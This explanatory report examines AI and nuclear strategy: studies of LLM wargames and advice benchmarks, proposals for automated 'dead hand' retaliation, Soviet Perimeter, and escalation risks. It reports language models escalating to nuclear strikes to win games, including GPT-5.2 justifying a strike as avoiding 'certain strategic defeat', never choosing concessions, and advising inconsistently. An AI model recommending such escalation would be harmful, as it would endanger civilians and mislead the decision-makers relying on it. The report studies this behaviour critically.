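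The game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear option, even an alert, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The rival saw the result but did not know it was an accident.

| Level reached or passed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% of games | 100% | 93% |
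| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached or passed the level of tactical use, meaning a strike on a military target with a smaller nuclear weapon. Two of the higher options are only threats, so this figure probably overstates the number of games with a nuclear explosion. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing something less extreme.

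GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use in every game and won six out of eight. On the last turn of one game it was losing, it justified a nuclear strike by writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

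Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times in about 650 decisions. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but only a quarter of nuclear moves led the rival to do so on its next turn.

### How the rules encouraged escalation

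Payne calls the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that the models' training may explain it. The rules of the game probably explain much of it. After every turn, the side that chose the higher-scoring option gained territory in proportion to the gap in scores, and a lead of five points won the game.

Suppose a gap of 200 in the hidden scores is worth one point of territory. If the rival chooses a tactical nuclear strike, which scores 450, a state that returns to its starting positions (a score of 0) loses 2.25 points. A state that makes a minor pullback (a score of −25) loses about 2.4 points and gets nothing in return. Whatever the rival does, conceding leaves a state with less territory than returning to its starting positions, so a model that was trying only to win would never concede.

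| Rule of the game | What it encourages | What differs in a real crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The more extreme action gains territory | Matching or exceeding the rival | One side's concession can bring one from the other |
| A five-point lead ends the game at once | A large strike that wins before the rival can respond | Surviving submarines can still retaliate |
| Threats to destroy cities gain less territory until someone has used a nuclear weapon | Using a small weapon before making a large threat | A threat may work without any nuclear use |
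| The instructions describe backing down as a disaster | Refusing to compromise | Leaders can trade concessions in secret, as they did over Cuba in 1962 |

The second rule matters most for deterrence. The game counts all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides choose it on the same turn. A state that launches one turn earlier can win outright, and its victim gets no later turn to retaliate. The game therefore largely removes the second strike, a real government's main reason not to attack.

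The effect of deadlines is also hard to separate from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that "all options must be considered" when a country faces destruction. Either statement might have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges the problem, but thinks the change was too consistent across scenarios for their content to explain it.

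The rules do not fully explain the results, since the models behaved differently under the same rules. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played a 40-turn game in which neither went beyond nuclear signalling, and Claude Sonnet 4 never chose all-out war. No people played the game, so there is no way to know whether they would have conceded more. The results are good evidence that these models will use nuclear weapons to win a game that rewards it, but much weaker evidence of what they would advise a president who also wanted to protect the country's cities.

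### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues tested advice more directly. In August 2026 they published a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Seventy-six concern escalation in a crisis or war, and the rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some of the scenarios. They gave every version to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

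In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Choosing at random would have given 40 per cent. Nearly all the nuclear recommendations were for threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

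This figure is not directly comparable with the 95 per cent in Payne's game, which is a share of whole games rather than single answers. An average game had about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. To reach 95 per cent, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent. The models were still more aggressive in the game, as one would expect from its rules, but the gap is smaller than it first appears.

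The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The table gives the figures for five of the eight models.

| Model | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% of prompts | 13% of prompts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

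Some of this disagreement is minor, such as four runs recommending a conventional threat and one recommending conventional force. But for 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore get different advice on whether to threaten nuclear war.

Part of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects each answer. Lowering it would make the answers more alike, but the officer would not see how close the model was to recommending something else. A consistent model may also still recommend escalation. Gemini, the most consistent model, recommended nuclear use more often than any other, though it also recommended no escalation most often.

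Which country the models advised mattered more than the added sentences. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. This could reflect differences in doctrine rather than bias, since Pakistan, for example, threatens to use nuclear weapons early. But the scenarios were otherwise identical, so part of the difference could come from how the models' training text portrays each country.

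Some versions included one sentence calling the situation a threat to national survival and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option. These sentences raised the nuclear share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no clear effect on the other five models. The sentences always appeared together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

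A fixed list of options can keep a leader from seeing the advice a model would otherwise give. The researchers also repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. In arms control, where the original options were only to cooperate or not, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and every time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

### Newer models and other languages

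Companies have since released more capable models than any of these, so the exact percentages are out of date. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models, including two newer Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against a country without nuclear weapons. Launching a nuclear strike would win the game immediately, and the target could not retaliate. The instructions said the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

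The table shows how often three of the models launched, with 30 runs for each combination of language and situation.

| The country's position | Sonnet 4.6, English / Japanese | Opus 4.6, English / Japanese | GPT-5.2, English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% / 90% | 90% / 43% | 100% / 100% |
| Level | 93% / 17% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 93% |
| Winning easily | 40% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 97% |

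The language a model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Sonnet 4.6 was winning easily and had an English prompt, its launch rate was 93 per cent if it was told to reason in English and 37 per cent if it was told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English seems to have no bearing on nuclear strategy, but it more than doubled the launch rate, which was 40 per cent for the same prompt with no instruction about reasoning language.

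Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, which is plausible but hard to check without the models' training data. The launch rates are a poor guide to real advice, since the game makes launching the winning move and attaches no penalty to it, but the differences among them are more informative. Opus and Sonnet have the same version number and developer, but in the level game one never launched in English and the other nearly always did. GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's games without deadlines but launched almost every time in this one. A government therefore has to test the exact model and instructions that its staff will use.

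### Forecasting a rival or exploring what could happen

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but that American planners should use language models to estimate how an enemy would react. In his hypothetical example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. A model estimates a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several.

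Planners in a war would have to guess at China's reaction anyway, and the intelligence estimates of 1984 show how badly people can guess. Peters concludes that it would be irresponsible not to use models if they predict better than people. But it would be very difficult to find out whether they do. Planners would have to see about 24 similar attacks pass without nuclear retaliation to reject a 12 per cent chance of it with 95 per cent confidence, and no government will ever have such a record.

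Payne's game required the models to predict each other's moves, which offers a limited test. Their forecasts were roughly right (within 50 points on the hidden scale) 51 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In 6 to 11 per cent of cases they were at least 200 points too low. Some of these errors came at critical moments, as when Gemini, near the end of one game, predicted an all-out conventional attack just as GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes. Human leaders may be harder to predict than other language models in a game with fixed rules.

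Peters also wants to give the models profiles of individual Chinese leaders. Payne notes that in Lamparth's 2024 experiment, models failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to show that they do before a profile of Xi Jinping could be much use.

There is a stronger case for using models to explore possibilities than to make forecasts. A model could play through the attack on Hainan hundreds of times to look for ways it might lead to nuclear war. In one run, Beijing might take the attack for the start of a counterforce campaign because China keeps missile submarines there. Planners can check that possibility against what they know about the base, and it is useful even if it appears in only one run out of 500. But they cannot check whether 10 per cent is the right probability for a strike on Guam.

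### A procedure for using the answers

Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating questions, shuffling the answers and varying the country when researchers test models. These practices would also help staff who use models for advice. Applied to the Hainan question, a full procedure could look like this:

1. Staff write down their own interpretations and options before they see the model's. Because of automation bias, people who start from a polished list are likely to edit it instead of asking what is missing.
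2. They give the model the evidence on both sides, including expected signs of war that have not appeared. They also ask for the best argument against each interpretation.
3. They run each question at least 30 times, with the options in a different order each time. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs, a single run has an 80 per cent chance of not showing it. Five runs have a 33 per cent chance, and 30 runs have about a 0.1 per cent chance.
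4. They vary the wording. They can change the names of the countries, remove a deadline or a sentence about national survival, and ask for the reasoning in another language. If a detail that should not matter changes the answer, they should give that answer little weight.
5. They use models from several developers. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement proves less, because the models have learned from much of the same text.
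6. They give the leader several interpretations and options, and no single recommendation from the software. A human adviser can still recommend one course, and the leader can question that person about the reasons.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed that analysts present each interpretation with estimates of how likely it is and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The table applies this method to Soviet behaviour in 1983 and 1984, using the Board's three interpretations and invented numbers.

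| Why Soviet leaders spoke of war | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda against new US missiles | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| A power struggle in Moscow | 25% | 5 | 1.25 |
| Real fear of an American attack | 15% | 60 | 9 |

If the analysis had given only one conclusion, it would have been "propaganda", which is close to the conclusion of the American estimates of 1984. The table shows why the least likely interpretation deserved the most attention. That interpretation would have supported easy precautions, such as making NATO exercises look less like preparations for war. During Able Archer, American officers saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to raise their own alert in response. The Board thought they had made the right choice but had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what the signs might mean.

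This procedure takes time. Running six wordings thirty times each on four models produces 720 answers, and although software can count them, people have to read the unusual ones. Staff should therefore do it in peacetime for the crises they consider most likely, and keep the results on file with the names of the people who checked them. A leader with ten minutes to decide could then use the file without anyone consulting a model.

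## Making nuclear threats credible without automating them

A government can have missiles that would survive an attack, a command network that works and reliable warning, and still fail to deter a rival who thinks it would never launch. A nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe because carrying it out would ruin the country that made the threat. It is even harder to believe when the aim is to protect an ally. In 1961 French President Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

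Strategists disagree about how much nuclear threats achieve beyond self-defence, and *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reviews both sides. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that such threats work for anything but self-defence. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept this, but India fought back. But US intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. So people can take a nuclear threat seriously, even without any special machinery behind it, when the state making it is about to lose something it values highly.

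### Threats that leave something to chance

Thomas Schelling argued that a state can make a nuclear threat credible by threatening to raise the risk of nuclear war rather than to start one deliberately. He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both, until the other gives in. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In the contest that follows, known as brinkmanship, each side tries to show that it will tolerate more risk than the other.

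Suppose losing a dispute rates −8 for one state and −4 for its rival, on the scale where complete destruction is −100. Neither would choose certain war over losing. But the first state would accept up to an 8 per cent risk of war to avoid losing, and the rival only up to 4 per cent. If the first state takes steps that create a 6 per cent risk, the rival should concede. The danger is that neither knows the other's limit, so if each thinks it cares more, both will keep raising the risk.

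The game of chicken shows a more drastic method. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. The numbers are again invented.

| | Rival backs down | Rival holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| We back down | 0 | −10 |
| We hold firm | 10 | −100 |

With these numbers, we should back down once we think the rival is more than 10 per cent likely to hold firm. If the rival visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, that figure rises to 100 per cent, and we have to choose between −10 for backing down and −100 for crashing. The rival gains by giving up a choice, but only if we see it happen and can still steer. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, both get −100.

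Governments can make nuclear threats more credible through milder steps than automation. They can put forces on high alert, let lower-ranking commanders launch, or make public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon. A leader can also try to seem irrational, which strategists call the madman strategy. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that in all these cases a person still has to decide to launch, and a rival may doubt that anyone would. A computer programmed to launch would do so, unless its programmers had also made it take the consequences into account.

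### The Soviet Perimeter system

The closest known example is Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. Its purpose was to get a retaliation order to the missiles even if an attack had killed the Soviet leaders. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes how the wider command system worked:

1. When early-warning sensors detected an attack, the leaders could issue a preliminary command. This made it possible for command posts to transmit a launch order, but did not itself order a launch.
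2. The command posts then waited for the leaders' decision.
3. If they lost contact with the leaders and had firm evidence of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they could give the order themselves.
4. Special missiles flew over the country and broadcast the order. Silo-based missiles that had survived would launch without any action by their crews.

Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only the set of missiles that broadcast the launch order, one of several ways to deliver it. Most of the last stage was automatic, but officers in a protected bunker still had to decide to start it, whereas a fully automatic system would launch without them.

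Whether Perimeter ever worked without them is disputed. In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026), the Russian opposition figure Mikhail Khodorkovsky describes a memorandum in which Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention. The Soviet Union was therefore presumably not using automatic retaliation at the time. Under the proposal, the leaders would have switched on the automatic mode when war seemed imminent and told the enemy they had done so. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who helped modernise the system after 2005, has since written that it can work in both "automated" and "automatic" mode. Podvig replies that this option already existed in the 1980s. Khalin's claim is evidence of what the equipment can do, but it doesn't show how Russia would use it.

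In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* and reports by two other outlets drew attention to a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Podvig agrees that Russia recently completed a major upgrade there, but says the system was not reactivated because Russia had never switched it off. The bunker is only one of many reserve command posts.

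Podvig doubts that the difference between the two modes matters much in such a bunker. If the rule is to launch when a red light comes on, an officer who turns the key differs little from a circuit that turns it automatically. That holds for an officer who always obeys the light, but officers have sometimes used their judgement. When the Soviet missile forces' command centre once sent out a preliminary command by mistake, only one missile division raised its readiness, because the others recognised the error. Podvig is more worried about automating the earlier stage, when someone has to judge the warning and decide whether to issue the preliminary command.

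Belyakov's proposal would have weakened that stage as well. Suppose a crisis carries a 1 per cent chance of each of three errors: a mistaken preliminary command, the bunker losing contact with living leaders, and its sensors falsely detecting nuclear explosions. If these errors are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million. If the leaders have already issued the preliminary command as a precaution, the chance rises to one in 10,000. A conventional war would raise it further, because bombing could cut the communications, and even a single accidental nuclear explosion could then look like the expected attack.

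Perimeter can also make a crisis safer, because leaders who are sure that someone will retaliate if they die have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. The protected bunkers and broadcasting missiles provide this assurance without the automatic mode. Perimeter did not work like the discarded steering wheel in the game of chicken, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. The public learned of it from the American expert Bruce Blair, whose source was a Soviet colonel, Valery Yarynich.

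### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States may need an automated system of its own. Ballistic missiles leave 15 to 30 minutes to respond, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. Hard-to-detect cruise missiles could destroy command posts before the president knew of an attack. In their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and order it. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the software itself would assess the attack.

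They also consider three alternatives. The United States could build forces that can absorb a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming. Or it could put its own fast missiles near its rivals' borders to frighten them into arms control. They see serious drawbacks in all three, but they also acknowledge AI's weaknesses. Software mastered the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, and nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They say their main concern is the shrinking time to decide, whichever solution the country chooses.

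Even some supporters of nuclear deterrence oppose the proposal. Peters is interested in AI forecasts but rules out letting a computer make the decision. O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

The most obvious problem is false alarms. Perimeter's officers had to wait for evidence of nuclear explosions, but Lowther and McGiffin's system would respond to a warning. If the warning system raised a false alarm on one day in 10,000, as in the earlier example, the chance of an accidental nuclear war within ten years would be about 31 per cent. If the president switched the system on only for a 30-day crisis, the chance would be 0.3 per cent, or 3 per cent if the crisis made false alarms ten times as common.

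The benefits of automated retaliation are also smaller than they seem. It would not prevent the deaths from a first strike, because it begins after the enemy has launched. Lowther and McGiffin's objection that relying on a second strike means accepting many of those deaths therefore applies to automated retaliation too. The six-minute deadline applies only to weapons and leaders that the attack could destroy, not to submarines at sea. The remaining danger is that nobody would be alive to give the submarines an order, which a government can address by deciding in advance who takes over.

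### Three surveys about Estonia

A state could also automate its weapons to take territory. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this might work by surveying people in Britain about a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it. The researchers chose Russia partly because, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has made no public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons.

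Everyone first read that President Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. This warning did not mention nuclear weapons. In a second version, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. Some people read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that AI would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

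In the first survey in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the share of people who thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 to 56 per cent when the threat became explicit. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| Effect of automation | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
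|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | Up 12 points | Up | No clear change (about 39% either way) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Down: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% without automation | Down, but possibly by chance | Down 9 points |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Up 13 points | Up | No clear change (28%, against 26%) |

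The second survey was a harder test because it left out the sentence about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, so people could imagine that Putin might still stop the machine. The Members of Parliament (MPs) read the same wording, but each saw both kinds of explicit threat. Showing them both helps with a sample of only 117, but it also makes it easier for them to guess what the researchers are looking for.

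The result for MPs is the most worrying, but it is also fragile. The nine-percentage-point difference represents about ten people. On the seven-point scale of support, automation moved the average MP by only 0.18 points, while making the threat explicit had moved the average by 0.39. A leader who wanted to frighten British MPs would therefore have gained about twice as much from making the threat explicit as from automating it.

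It is also unclear why automation affected the MPs. In theory, it works by making nuclear use seem more likely, but the MPs did not think nuclear use or accidents were more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify to voters a decision to back down if a machine was involved. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey tested neither, and the sample was so small that the effect could be partly due to chance.

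No survey can show what leaders would do in a real crisis. A prime minister would have secret intelligence, advisers, allies to consult and a way to talk to Moscow, and would know that the consequences were real. The surveys also tested only the target of the threat, not whether Putin would give a computer that much power. Leaders are usually reluctant to give up control.

The surveys also did not test the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that the machine is on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state would be very unlikely to share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A test launch could show that the machine works but not that it has been left on, and a state could get the benefits of the threat without the risk by bluffing.

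They think even a doubtful claim might work, and the game of chicken shows why. Suppose we think a human leader would have a 5 per cent chance of carrying out the threat, and a machine a 95 per cent chance. We should then back down if we think there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that the machine is on. If we would lose 70 points by backing down instead of 10, perhaps because it would destroy an alliance, that figure rises to about 22 per cent. But if such weak claims are enough, every state in a dispute has a reason to make them, and governments will soon learn to ignore them.

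### Other ways to make a threat believable

| Source of credibility | Why a rival may believe the threat | What control the government loses |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable forces | A surprise attack cannot prevent retaliation | Very little, since leaders can wait |
| Succession and delegation | Killing the leaders cannot prevent retaliation | Some: more people could launch by mistake or without permission |
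| Limited options | A small strike is less suicidal than a large one | Control over what happens next, which depends on the rival |
| Forces based with allies | An attack on the ally is also an attack on those forces | Some: it becomes harder to stay out of a war |
| Automated launch | Nobody can hesitate | Nearly all of it once the machine is on |

Survivable forces and a plan for succession are enough to deter an all-out attack on the country itself. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave others the authority to launch in some circumstances. This authority could be misused, but a government can limit that risk by requiring two command posts to agree, as in the earlier example with ten posts. It can also let the authority take effect only after contact is lost and nuclear explosions are confirmed, and end it as soon as contact returns.

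These measures do little to make threats on behalf of allies credible, because a rival may believe that the United States could destroy Moscow but doubt that it would do so to defend Estonia. Limited nuclear options are meant to make such threats more believable. Suppose all-out war would be a loss of 100 points, and a small nuclear strike had a 30 per cent chance of leading to it. A state could then credibly threaten a small strike with more than 30 points at stake, instead of more than 100. But the smaller expected loss also makes it more tempting to carry out the threat, and the 30 per cent is a guess about how an enemy would behave after a nuclear attack.

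Stationing conventional troops in an ally's territory is probably a better way to reassure it than automating nuclear threats. Britain leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia, so a Russian invasion would probably kill British soldiers, and the British government would find it hard to stay out of the war. The deployment limits the government's options in advance, as in the game of chicken, but a person still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Formal defence pacts also seem to help. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2014 study by Fuhrmann and Sechser, who found that countries with a defence pact with a nuclear state were less often the targets of violent disputes. This may be partly because nuclear states prefer to sign pacts with countries they would defend anyway.

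Basing nuclear weapons with allies, as France now plans to do temporarily with its nuclear-armed jets, makes the promise to defend them more visible. But the jets may be easier to destroy at an unfamiliar airfield. As with mobile launchers, moving them routinely in peacetime is safer than moving them suddenly in a crisis.

### Responding to an automated threat

The best time to respond to a rival's automated launch system is before it is switched on, because the ability to retaliate can deter a leader from activating the system but cannot deter the system once it is running. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest announcing in advance that any state that builds one will face penalties such as economic sanctions. If Horowitz's earlier argument is right, a rival whose forces and command posts are secure should also be less tempted to automate.

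They recommend that NATO use war games to prepare for an automated threat, including by practising how to judge whether the threat is really automated. Spies and intercepted messages may help, and so may knowing the leader's situation. A leader who is losing a war, or who distrusts the army, is more likely to have taken the risk of automating than one who is winning.

The target also needs to know exactly what would trigger a launch. In the surveys, the trigger was missiles and strike aircraft, so NATO could still have helped Estonia in other ways. However, explicit nuclear threats also reduced public support for these alternatives, so a government would have to explain why they were safer. The government should also keep its aircraft away from the sensors unless it has decided to defy the threat.

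Jamming an automated retaliation system's sensors or cutting its communications might stop it, but could also bring it closer to launching, because a system like Perimeter treats lost contact as one of the signs of a successful attack. Building a similar system in response would be worse, because neither side could then back down in a crisis.

The rival's leaders switched the machine on and can probably switch it off, so the target should keep talking to them and offer them a way to turn it off without humiliation. For example, it could agree to talks on condition that the machine stays off throughout.

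Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that target states declare publicly that they will not give in to nuclear threats. Such a declaration makes it harder to back down later, so it is useful only if the rival hears it in time to change course. Before a crisis begins, a government that means to defend an ally whatever happens should say so and station troops on the ally's territory.

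## Keeping a conventional war from becoming nuclear

British troops in Estonia help deter Russia partly because fighting that involved them could spread. If fighting began, Britain and Russia would probably both want to keep it conventional, but they could still bring nuclear war closer without meaning to. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation. It could happen if a conventional strike hit something that also serves nuclear forces, if the fighting moved faster than leaders could follow, or if an uncrewed vehicle did something nobody intended.

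None of these dangers began with AI.

| Danger | What was already present | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that hit nuclear forces | Missiles, satellites and networks with both nuclear and conventional uses | Faster target-finding, so a conventional campaign destroys more of them |
| Fighting that outruns leaders | Fast missiles and surprise attacks | Faster planning, and leaders who need software to keep up |
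| Incidents with uncrewed vehicles | Collisions, lost contact and vague orders | More vehicles, no crew to notice a mistake, and errors that are hard to explain afterwards |

### Conventional strikes that hit nuclear forces

In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen warned that a conventional war could wear down Soviet nuclear forces even if NATO had no plan to fight a nuclear one. For example, American crews hunting Soviet attack submarines in northern waters might also sink submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders would not know whether the sinkings were deliberate, and they would have fewer nuclear weapons left each week.

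James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment later applied this argument to warning and command networks. He calls the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems "entanglement". The satellites that warn Washington of a nuclear attack can also detect conventional missiles and help shoot them down. In a conventional war, China would therefore have a reason to attack the satellites, but Washington might think a nuclear strike was coming. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons.

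AI increases this risk mainly by making conventional attacks more effective. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Suppose a country has 100 launchers for such missiles, 30 of them with nuclear warheads, and an attacker that only wants to protect its air bases from conventional missiles cannot tell which are which. If it destroys 20 launchers, it will hit about six nuclear ones on average. If better image recognition lets it destroy 60, it will hit about 18, even though its intentions are the same. Software that could tell the two kinds apart would let the attacker avoid the nuclear launchers, but it would also make a deliberate counterforce attack easier.

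AI could also entangle conventional and nuclear systems in new ways. If one system combines sensor data for both air defence and nuclear warning, an attack meant to blind the air defences would also blind the nuclear warning officers.

The war in Ukraine provides some evidence that leaders can tolerate some damage to their nuclear forces and warning systems. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024, and airfield attacks in 2025 damaged part of Russia's bomber force. Russia's published doctrine allows for nuclear use after attacks that undermine its ability to retaliate, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. Russia would find the same attacks by American forces much harder to tolerate.

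### Fighting that outruns leaders

Armed forces want AI partly to act before an opponent can respond, at what the former US deputy defense secretary Robert Work called "machine speed". Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government that fears a very fast conventional defeat may authorize commanders in advance to launch nuclear weapons, and may rely more on launch on warning. Hypersonic missiles could cause the same fear, but Horowitz thinks AI is different because leaders who are short of time may also hand some of their judgement to software.

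The best counter-argument, also from Horowitz, is that nuclear states' war plans already allow for conventional defeat. Planners often assume that nuclear weapons will matter only after the conventional war has gone badly, so they expect stress and short deadlines. Even a very fast defeat would therefore not necessarily undermine deterrence.

This is convincing for a state with submarines at sea, which could still retaliate after losing an army in three days. It is less convincing if the nuclear forces share bases and networks with the losing army, and Horowitz makes an exception for shared command systems. A state that keeps its warheads in storage may plan to move them to their launchers during the first week of a war. If it could lose within two days, it would have to move them earlier, perhaps before any fighting, and its rival might see that as preparation for a nuclear attack.

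Speed also makes it harder to keep conventional attacks away from nuclear forces. Suppose 2 per cent of the targets planners propose have some nuclear role, and a senior official needs half an hour to consider each of these. Suppose also that the staff who check the target list miss 5 per cent of the targets with a nuclear role.

| | 50 proposed targets a day | 1,000 proposed targets a day |
|---|---|---|
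| Targets with a nuclear role | 1 a day | 20 a day |
| Time to consider them all | 30 minutes a day | 10 hours a day |
| Unrecognised in a 30-day war | 1 or 2 | 30 |

The staff make 20 times as many mistakes in the second column, even though they are just as careful. A second check with the same error rate would cut the 30 mistakes to one or two, if its errors were independent of those in the first check. Commanders in a hurry would be tempted to drop the second check, or to use the same software to propose and check the targets.

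### Incidents with uncrewed vehicles

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an uncrewed American aircraft over the Black Sea, flew in front of it, then struck and destroyed it. According to *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), the Russian pilot would have broken a US–Russian agreement on naval and air encounters if the American aircraft had carried a crew. People were flying the drone remotely, so AI was not to blame, but the case shows a gap in rules that governments wrote for crewed ships and aircraft.

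The incident led to no further fighting, and the two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. Losing a machine may be easier to forgive than losing a crew. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss. But for the same reason, a pilot may be more willing to harass or shoot down an aircraft with nobody on board.

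AI lets armed forces operate many more vehicles, because each no longer needs its own pilot. If each close encounter with a rival had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one such accident in a year would be 2 per cent with 200 encounters and 39 per cent with 5,000. Most armed forces also have relatively little experience of operating uncrewed systems, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank.

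Unclear orders could be as dangerous as faulty software. If a commander tells an underwater drone to follow any submarine that leaves a certain port, it may follow a missile submarine. A human captain might realise this looks like preparation for a first strike and ask for new orders. The drone would need an instruction that covered this case, and it might be out of contact for days.

War plans that allow for conventional defeat are little help with accidents, which can happen before a war begins. Governments' usual patience about lost drones is more reassuring, but it has mostly involved single aircraft in places where neither side expected an attack. It might not last if a swarm of drones moved towards a submarine base during a crisis over Taiwan.

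### India and Pakistan, and Iran

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. Perry World House describes the fighting as a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers and says it quickly grew to include Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan. One of India's targets was Nur Khan, an air base close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. On 10 May the two armies' heads of operations agreed by telephone to stop fighting.

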